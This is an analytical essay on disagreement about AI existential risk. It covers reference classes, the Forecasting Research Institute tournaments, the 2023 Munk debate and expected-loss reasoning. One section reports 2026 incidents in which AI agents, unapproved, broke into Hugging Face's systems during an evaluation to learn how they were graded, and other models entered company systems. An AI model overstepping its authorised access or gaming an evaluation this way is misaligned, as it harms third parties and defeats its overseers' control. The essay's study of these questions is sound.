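The choice of reference class greatly changes the estimated risk from AI. Humanity has survived every past invention, which is reassuring if AI is classed as one. If AI is classed as a newly arrived species more capable than its neighbours, as in the second species argument, the relevant record is one in which about half of large mammal species disappeared. A forecaster would normally look for a narrower class that fits both descriptions, but no past invention has pursued its own goals and outperformed its makers, so no base rate can be calculated for that class.

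Kokotajlo proposed a partial remedy in a 2021 LessWrong post, *Taboo "Outside View"*. Psychologists introduced the term "outside view" for reference-class forecasting, which means estimating from the frequency of similar past cases instead of from the details of the current case. Kokotajlo found that people were also using it for many other things, including extrapolating trends, deferring to the majority, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound weird. The research that supports reference-class forecasting isn't evidence for these other methods, so the shared term makes them seem better supported than they are. He recommended that people stop using the term and say which method they mean.

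His advice to state one's method is useful for the argument from past technologies. Some optimists who appeal to history count past cases, some distrust an idea because it is strange, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly extend a causal model. These methods have different weaknesses, so a critic who attacks the wrong one will seem to have missed the point. But the advice can't settle the dispute, because two people can state their methods clearly and still classify AI differently.

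Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two positions in the AI risk debate as worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence, and they expect the differences to be hard to resolve empirically. One heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

### What the 2026 incidents added

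An incident in July 2026 provided evidence about AI itself. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the evaluation was grading them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), no human knew of or approved this. The agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure.

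Other companies found similar cases. Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* reports that Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of four companies, and that Google's Gemini got into three during cybersecurity experiments. It also cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents.

These cases are a kind of possibility proof that pessimists had lacked. They show that agents can act outside the scope their developers authorised, in large numbers, without anyone noticing at first. They don't establish a base rate, because nobody has published the total number of actions the agents took, so tens of thousands of incidents could be a large or tiny share.

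Commentators immediately began looking for analogies. Martin Fowler, a software engineer, compared the incidents in *Fragments* (2026) to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, chose the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell student released in November 1988. It copied itself more than he intended and within a day infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of the Berkman Klein Center recommends treating independent agents as something like a new species, and he and his colleagues teach the subject by analogy with domesticating animals. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, propose a class between tool and species for things that were once tame but have slipped out of control, like the imported goats that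 stripped islands of their vegetation. They also include the printing press, which spread the Reformation far beyond anything its early users planned, until states brought the new Bibles under their control.

| Class | Precedent | What the precedent suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident (Fowler) | An escaped virus | The builders' precautions were inadequate |
| Malicious or faulty software (Azhar) | The Morris worm | Quick disruption, then new defences |
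| Feral technology (Ravetz and colleagues) | Island goats, the printing press | Lasting upheaval that people may or may not tame |
| New species (Harvard Magazine) | Domesticated animals | People must learn to live with entities they don't fully control |

Sceptics mostly deny that the agents wanted anything. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have long criticised environmental apocalypticism, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the explanation of the agent swarm "relatively mundane". A law scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire argues that agents don't go rogue. It says that software with a fixed objective and no stated limits will pursue every option for achieving it, and that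 computer scientists have understood this for decades.

The law scholar offers this explanation of the machine's behavior as reassurance, but it closely matches Russell's reason for alarm about badly stated objectives. The two disagree about whether developers can reliably set the limits, and whether they could still do so with far more capable machines.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe two camps. The AI safety community sees a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while cybersecurity practitioners see companies that neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor side mainly with the practitioners and say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they deny that control is solved, and they want urgent investment so that it keeps pace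 with agents' abilities.

They also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They say they underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities would grow, and therefore how quickly it could improve at tasks such as hacking.

These errors affect the part of the causal model that was supposed to guarantee safety. "AI as Normal Technology" argued in 2025 that risks come mainly from deployment, and that a badly behaved system would fail its early tests and never reach an important job. But at Hugging Face, the harm happened during a test. The AI Futures Project had objected that year that the most aggressive actors would set the pace, citing an untested update after which xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". The incidents fit that expectation better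 than the essay's picture of careful organisations.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their continuity hypothesis has also held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and society reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. Cars and planes became safer in roughly the same way. However, the evidence has a selection problem, because agents that hid their tracks well would not be among the known cases. Companies can reduce this problem by searching their old records for incidents that nobody noticed, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack.

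The incidents have narrowed the dispute a little. Narayanan and Kapoor now say they agree with the safety community on many policies for improving control, and they credit it with keeping up pressure on companies. They still class AI as a normal technology, and say one test of that framework will be whether the public reaction changes how companies behave.

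## Forecasters who were paid to agree and did not

Writers who trade essays can skip points they would rather not answer, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree because they misunderstand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI and had them make numerical forecasts and explain them to the other side. Although neither project was about analogies, they are the nearest thing to an experiment on the role hypothesis. If each side is mainly mistaking what the other's analogies are for, months of discussion should bring their forecasts closer together.

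### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions a year or two ahead. The rest were experts on particular threats, including AI. Over four stages, participants worked in teams to revise their forecasts and the written reasons for them.

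FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback". For questions about years after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters gave their own estimates and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. FRI also gave prizes for good written reasons. Participants could win money by understanding the other camp and by persuading it, but not simply by agreeing with it.

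Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with FRI, gives the final medians. In the table, "catastrophe" means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
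| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. FRI asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their minds, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

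Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI could cause extinction. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times for 2100. A survey after the tournament found a similar pattern. Among those who answered it, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. On the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, which only reduced the ratio between the groups from nine to six. With the deadline also extended to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of a little over two.

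Reciprocal scoring also gives a rough measure of how well the camps knew each other's views. Superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did, so ignorance of what the experts believed can't explain why they disagreed. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI, however, overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. The measure covers only forecasts, not whether each camp understood the other's arguments.

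Discussion was also uneven. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but were mostly unproductive after a couple of weeks. He thought FRI had spread the effort too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant recalled a forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 people would ever be born in the future. A reader of Hadshar's summary noted that 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect whom FRI recruited as experts.

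### What the teams wrote

The tournament's organisers reported that forecasters "often talked past each other" despite encouragement to engage. They traced this to different priors, levels of analysis and views of how well societies adapt to danger. Above all, each side used its prior to justify a different burden of proof.

Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments, which Hadshar quotes at length. Some of these arguments fit the role hypothesis well. On one team, forecasters with low estimates said that the logistics of killing nearly everyone made it very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Forecasters with high estimates listed ways it could happen, such as an engineered pathogen, a nuclear war or self-replicating nanobots. One cited the disruption caused by Covid as evidence that an AI with control of supply chains could do great harm.

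Both camps also appealed to the record of AI forecasts. Low forecasters cited bold predictions that had failed, including those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. High forecasters replied that recent progress had often exceeded expert predictions. One cited a Hypermind tournament in which forecasters underestimated progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety. This was reference-class tennis, in which both camps estimated how often and in which direction AI forecasts go wrong, but from different sets of forecasts. Explaining the difference between a possibility proof and a base rate wouldn't settle the disagreement.

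Forecasters who gave low risk estimates also made claims about what can happen. One argued that humanity would survive the worst possible bioweapon if a single tribe completely isolated itself.

| | Claims about what can happen | Claims from a record or trend |
|---|---|---|
| For a higher forecast | Control of supply chains could do great harm | Forecasters have recently underestimated AI |
| For a lower forecast | One isolated tribe could survive a bioweapon | Earlier predictions about AI failed |

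The most common argument against extinction was about logistics. Two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, so an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. One team added that nobody would expect an AGI to exterminate the world's raccoons. These forecasters addressed their opponents' claim by asking whether each proposed mechanism could kill everyone. High forecasters replied that an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding would kill the remote tribes without looking for them.

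The difficulty of reaching people in remote places like the Sahara can't explain the whole gap, however. A catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity without reaching them, and the experts' median probability for that was still more than five times the superforecasters'.

### Who has to prove what

In one sense, the burden of proof is another way of describing a prior. The typical sceptic in FRI's later study began with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 999, and the typical worried participant began with 25%, or 1 to 3. Because these odds differ by a factor of 333, moving the sceptic to 25% would take evidence 333 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Moving the worried participant to 0.1% would take equally strong evidence in the other direction. Each can therefore sincerely believe that the burden of proof lies with the other, without either misunderstanding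 what an analogy is for.

The burden of proof can also concern action, meaning how much evidence people need before they spend money or pass laws, and here the camps were close. FRI asked participants before and after the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a budget of $50 billion among the various risks. Both camps gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters in the second survey put nuclear weapons first for the $50 billion. A sceptic in the later study wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance. This argument rests on the size of the stakes, so it works even for people who think the danger is improbable.

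The camps differed most over what kind of evidence can meet the burden of proof. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the later study, found that the sceptics mostly weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but would change their estimates after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The worried group gave more weight to arguments with several steps.

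Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is an argument of this kind. He multiplied a 65% chance that people will be able to build the relevant systems, an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to, a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems will then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. The product is about 14%. Nobody can check the figures against a record, and lowering each by 20 percentage points would reduce the product to about 2%. A reader of Hadshar's summary suspected that such chains are also biased, because people who can't picture a step clearly choose numbers near 50%. A sceptic who distrusts the method can understand every step and still barely change their estimate.

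### Eight weeks with the other side

The tournament's critics had an explanation that would favour the role hypothesis. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. FRI designed its next project partly to test this.

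In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks considering only AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had argued well for that estimate. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. FRI asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky before they started.

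The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the worried group spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined that as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

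| | Start, median | End, median | Start, mean | End, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

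Little of this movement seems to have come from the discussion. Three of the six participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public had taken the risk more seriously than they expected after GPT-4's release. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI taking control without destroying humanity, and one gave no reason. The sixth, who had apparently been treating the extinction of other species as a base rate, had come to understand better how often species went extinct after humans arose. This is the only recorded case in which a worried participant changed a forecast because of thinking harder about a precedent.

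Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards. They count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. This matters more for the role hypothesis than the medians do, because people who can accurately restate the other side's case are no longer talking past each other.

Their account of what divided the groups also fits the hypothesis badly. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has "often" led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals on most continents. "Often" is a claim about frequency, so both groups were using the past as a base rate, but they were counting different things.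 One weakness of the worried group's record is that nearly all of it comes from one species, ours.

### What the sceptics already granted

A possibility proof can change someone's mind only if they doubt that something is possible. The answers to FRI's other questions suggest that by 2023 the sceptics had very little doubt of that kind.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
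| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The severe harms were extinction, the loss of half the population to misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

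The last question was worded much like the second species argument. It asked when AI's power over humans would match or exceed the power people held over other animals in 2023. The typical sceptic expected AI to become that powerful, but four centuries later than the typical worried participant did. Citing gorillas or Neanderthals to such a sceptic would therefore support a claim they already accepted.

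The sceptics didn't think displacement had to be disastrous, and the question allowed for a good outcome. They also thought that killing every human would stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger in time. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about the same things, speed and defence. Many sceptics found even their own low estimates worrying, and one put the other camp's label, "risk-concerned", in scare quotes because it fitted them too.

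### Questions that would change minds

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates of catastrophe. FRI turned 33 of them into quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and studied four in more depth. For each crux C and catastrophe U, a participant's estimates should satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U given not C)

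At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was 5 to 10% as informative as knowing whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and has a crux with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The second puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and also has a crux with a 20% chance of resolving yes, but here a yes would raise the estimate to 3.37% and a no would lower it to 0.41%.

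One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would alarm the sceptics, and a no would reassure the worried group because AI would have improved for years without these abilities appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

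The expected narrowing is small partly because of the arithmetic. If two people agree on how likely a yes is, then by the formula above each one's average estimate after the answer equals their estimate before it, so on average the gap between them can't shrink. In the 2022 tournament the two camps had often agreed about short-term developments in AI, which left few near-term questions that could bring them together. An improbable answer could still matter a great deal, but it adds little to the expected narrowing because each answer is weighted by its probability.

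By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, so accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose prior to trust either.

The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, so much of the evidence that would persuade one group would not persuade the other. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to what the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023, though the agents involved didn't copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure.

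Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new information. The result may also mean that people hold some of these views partly on trust, in which case an argument about analogies wouldn't directly change them.

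### What months of discussion can test

This evidence counts against a strong version of the role hypothesis, in which confusion about roles causes most of the gap. Participants understood each other's arguments, and the sceptics had accepted most of what a possibility proof could show, yet a gap of about 20 percentage points remained. A weaker version could still be true, in which confusion about roles causes trouble in public arguments and on social media, where nobody has to summarise an opponent's view before replying.

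The selection of participants also limits the test. FRI took its 2023 sceptics from people who had kept their low forecasts through months of discussion in the tournament. It chose the other group for strong concern about AI and an ability to defend it. People whom an explanation of roles could have persuaded may have changed their minds earlier, or may never have qualified for either group.

People also often fail to converge in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with an academic opponent to settle a disagreement. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. So one might expect a stalemate among 22 forecasters whatever the cause of their disagreement.

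Karger and colleagues suggest that another cause is people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their views, which they do more freely when no early result can prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is consistent with bias, but people who sincerely think the danger will arrive with much more capable systems would forecast the same way.

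Neither study varied how participants understood an analogy. A direct test would give everyone the same precedents, such as the hominids and the record of past inventions, and tell a randomly chosen half which were meant to show what can happen and which were meant to show how often it happens. Everyone would then estimate P(possible) and P(catastrophe given possible) separately and restate the other side's claim. If confusion about the precedents' roles matters, the half who were told should restate the claim more accurately and differ less over P(possible). People who have never thought much about AI would be better subjects than FRI's sceptics, who had little doubt left about possibility.

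## A public debate over whether AI poses an existential threat

On June 22, 2023, a few weeks after FRI's second project ended, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a public debate in Toronto on the same question. The audience voted yes or no instead of giving numerical forecasts. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, spoke for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had worked with Bostrom to estimate the risk from particle colliders. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

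### "Poses a threat"

The motion doesn't specify how probable the catastrophe has to be. People say that a cracked dam poses a threat to the town below even if it will probably hold, so the harm needn't be likely. But a bare possibility of harm isn't enough, since any dam could fail and nobody calls every sound dam a threat. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, read out Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers the extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent destruction of its potential. That definition sets how bad the outcome has to be, but not how likely.

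The two sides read the motion in opposite ways. A LessWrong post, *Munk debate on AI*, quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". Both can be right, since a one-in-a-million risk is above zero but negligible. The speakers against the motion conceded that they couldn't call the risk zero, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. In closing, their opponents argued that the motion required only a non-zero probability, which would mean the concession had already decided the debate.

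Bengio and Tegmark made stronger claims in interviews with the Canadian news site The Hub just before they went on stage. Tegmark said that the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that a gradual loss of control to machines was the most likely outcome. Bengio said that once AI smarter than people was easily accessible, it was "almost certain" that someone would instruct it in ways that could lead to major catastrophes. Asking the audience to accept only "not zero" made the motion easier to defend. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, another LessWrong post, recommended that speakers in future debates open by explaining how low the bar is. That may win votes, but it also lets the other side concede the point without changing its mind about anything.

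Tegmark also asked the speakers against the motion for their probability that machines would replace most human work within twenty years, and for their plan to avoid disaster if that happened. They called the existential risk low but found it hard to put a figure on it.

### Turbojets, mammoths and calculators

LeCun mainly compared AI to jet engines. He told The Hub that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", and that asking for safe human-level AI before anyone had invented it was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. On stage he described building a system about as smart as a mouse, checking that it behaved, and only then building a smarter one. This is an argument about likelihood, because such a process should make disaster very improbable. Tegmark replied that the process suits weaker technologies. He argued that weapons have grown more destructive, from rocks to bombs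 to nuclear weapons, and that learning from mistakes stops working once a single mistake is too large.

LeCun also said that if people can't make AI safe, they won't build it. He cited as precedents nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. But Orion ended after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, so it is partly an example of the kind of government restriction that Tegmark wanted.

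Bengio observed that LeCun was proposing solutions to the safety problem, which implied there was a problem to solve. LeCun was describing the risk that remains after engineers have done their work as "negligible", while Bengio was talking about the risk that makes that work necessary.

The comparison with extinct species came up when Mitchell criticised a familiar scenario in which people tell an AI to fix climate change and it does so by wiping them out. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have the common sense to know that they didn't mean that. Her opponents answered that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, and cited the extinction of the mammoths. Tegmark had told The Hub that people usually drive species extinct as a by-product, for instance by cutting down a rainforest for money. The comparison is a possibility proof,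 which is a suitable reply to the idea that intelligence is enough to make a machine considerate.

LeCun used orangutans in the same way. He told The Hub that they "don't have any desire to dominate anybody", unlike chimpanzees and baboons, so an intelligent creature need not want to dominate others. Tegmark and Bengio had claimed only that intelligent machines might try to dominate us, so the example refutes a stronger claim than theirs. The mammoth and orangutan examples show that intelligent creatures can be dangerous or harmless to others, but they don't show which kind people will build.

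Readers of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* were clearer than the speakers about what one argument proved. They were discussing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. One reader accepted the thesis but said it showed only that a dangerous AI was possible, not that one was likely. Another agreed, but defended the thesis as a reply to the claim that sufficient intelligence would make an AI good. The first reader accepted that too. As the role hypothesis predicts, they agreed on what the argument proved once its role was pointed out, though they still disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

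The speakers against the motion appealed most clearly to the record of past technologies when Griffiths asked whether people might gradually hand over their decisions to machines that made better ones. They said that writing and calculators had raised similar fears, and that people had adapted without losing their ability to remember or reason. LeCun compared AI to the printing press. Their opponents rejected past technologies as a reference class. They said that people moved from physical to mental work when machines became stronger than them in the Industrial Revolution, but that superhuman AI would be better than people at both.

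The side opposing the motion also cited the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. The disaster didn't come, but as with the ozone layer, people had acted on the warning, with companies and governments spending years repairing their software.

### The vote

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, provisionally called the debate a draw, and promised to email everyone a ballot.

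Munk Debates reports a swing of three percentage points against the motion, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%, and names LeCun and Mitchell's side the winner. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, gives the gain as four points. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people did. If 10% had switched to "no" and 7% to "yes", the swing would also have been three points. The people who answered the email may also have differed from those who voted in the hall.

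Even a perfect count wouldn't show what the audience believed about the danger. A person who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could have voted "yes" because 5% is more than zero, or "no" because catastrophe probably won't happen. Some of the swing could have come from people who reinterpreted the motion without changing their estimate.

### Multiplying by the stakes

A small risk can still deserve attention if the loss would be large enough. Before the debate, Bengio said that the missing ingredients of human-level AI might take a few years or several decades to find, and asked, "can we take a chance?" In decision theory, the usual way to make this exact is to multiply:

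expected loss = probability × size of the loss

Suppose a government is comparing AI with an epidemic that has a 50% chance of killing two million people. The AI rows below differ only in the probability of extinction and in whose lives count. The 0.38% figure is the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100, and the other numbers are invented.

| Danger | Probability | Lives lost if it happens | Expected loss |
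|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 50% | 2 million | 1 million |
| AI, superforecasters' median | 0.38% | 8 billion | 30 million |
| AI, one in 10,000 | 0.01% | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| AI, one in a billion | 0.0000001% | 8 billion | 8 |
| AI, one in a billion, counting future people | 0.0000001% | 10¹⁸ | 1 billion |

By the superforecasters' estimate, AI will almost certainly not kill everyone, but its expected death toll is still thirty times that of the epidemic. The two tolls are equal when the chance of extinction is one in 8,000. Someone who thinks the chance is well above that can consider AI the larger risk without arguing that catastrophe is likely.

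The risk with the most expected deaths isn't always the best one to spend money on. If a vaccine programme would halve the chance of the epidemic, it would save an expected 500,000 lives. If the same money would cut the risk from AI by one hundredth, it would save about 304,000. A pessimist therefore also has to show that the proposed policy would reduce the danger.

### Pascal's mugging

The last row of the table shows how this reasoning can go wrong. A one-in-a-billion danger outweighs everything else once the calculation includes enough people who might live in the future. Yudkowsky named the general problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God even at long odds. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a thousand lives in return. You don't believe him,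 so he raises the offer to a trillion lives, then to a number too long to write down. If you keep giving him a one-in-a-trillion chance of telling the truth, some promise will be large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the right choice.

One reply is that doubt should grow with the size of the promise. If the stranger promises N lives and you think he has a 1/N² chance of delivering, the expected benefit is 1/N, which shrinks as the promise grows. This works when the size of the claim is itself a reason to doubt it. It is less clear that it applies to AI, where the number of possible victims depends on the size of the population, not on the person giving the warning.

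On stage, Bengio answered a similar objection, that the danger was pure speculation. He said that nobody has any evidence of a teapot orbiting between Jupiter and Saturn, but there is clear evidence that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. This evidence separates AI from the mugger's magic powers, but it is only about capability, and the step from capability to catastrophe still needs an argument.

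Most pessimists have a simpler answer to the mugging, because their estimates aren't tiny. People insure their houses against risks well below 1%, and nobody considers that a mugging. At 0.38%, AI is also the largest item in the calculation even without counting future generations. But someone who relies on "not zero", as Tegmark did on stage, can't give this answer, because the risk in the one-in-a-billion row also meets that standard.

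The standard that any non-zero risk is enough also works against the pessimists, because slowing AI might delay the tool that stops a pandemic and so would pose an existential threat too. LeCun argued that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people and would use it to stop them, and a reader of the LessWrong post thought AI would probably help with other threats to human survival. Mitchell warned on stage that halting AI because of unfounded fears would be like halting vaccines for the same reason. Deciding whether to slow AI therefore requires estimating both risks and comparing them.

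### Whether governments can use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI existential catastrophe well enough to guide policy. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, the year before their account of AI as a normal technology. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to help, but they write that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. They argue that forecasts of rare or unique events far in the future shouldn't guide policy unless they concern purely physical systems, such as the orbit of an asteroid. Their subtitle says that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification", meaning that a guess looks like a measurement when it is given as a percentage.

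Such guesses are hard to correct from a forecaster's record. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. About 300 disasters in a row would have to not happen before the first forecaster's record looked doubtful, since 1% risks would produce a run that long only one time in twenty. Nobody has 300 comparable cases of AI that might cause human extinction. The gap between 1% and 0.01% is the difference between 80 million expected deaths and 800,000, so an error too small to detect can change where AI ranks in the table.

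Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also think restrictive policies would probably increase existential risk. On their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, the reader Aryeh Englander asked how anyone could be confident that restrictions make things worse if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions. He concluded only that their argument doesn't settle whether governments should restrict AI. His objection succeeds against a confident prediction that restrictions would increase risk, but it doesn't refute the advice to prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or small.

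The 2024 Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. For a Bayesian, a probability expresses how confident someone is, so it doesn't need a reference class. On this view, a government that does nothing is also acting as though the risk were low. This explains why a person can give a probability for an unprecedented event, but it doesn't explain why a government should trust that number.

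A more practical reply came from a doctoral student who works on modelling AI risk. In a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, the student wrote that a figure for the probability of doom matters only in relation to particular choices, and that the first step is to work out what probability would change each choice. Suppose that requiring companies to report dangerous incidents is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 0.1%, and that banning the largest training runs is worthwhile only above 2%. The superforecasters and the AI experts, whose median estimates in FRI's tournament were 0.38% and 3%, should then both support the reporting rule, but only the experts should support the ban. An unreliable estimate can therefore be good enough to settle one policy question but not another. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that both groups might be wrong by far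 more than the gap between them.

The motion in Toronto didn't propose a policy, so it had no such threshold. *Munk debate on AI* suggested that a better motion would have been "We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity."

### The four speakers since the debate

A LessWrong post on who lost the debate reported Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. A comment posted there soon afterwards, evidently by Bengio, explained that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Several uncertain steps separate building such AI from catastrophe. When the newsletter Obsolete interviewed him in 2024, it introduced him as warning that advanced AI "could" drive humanity extinct.

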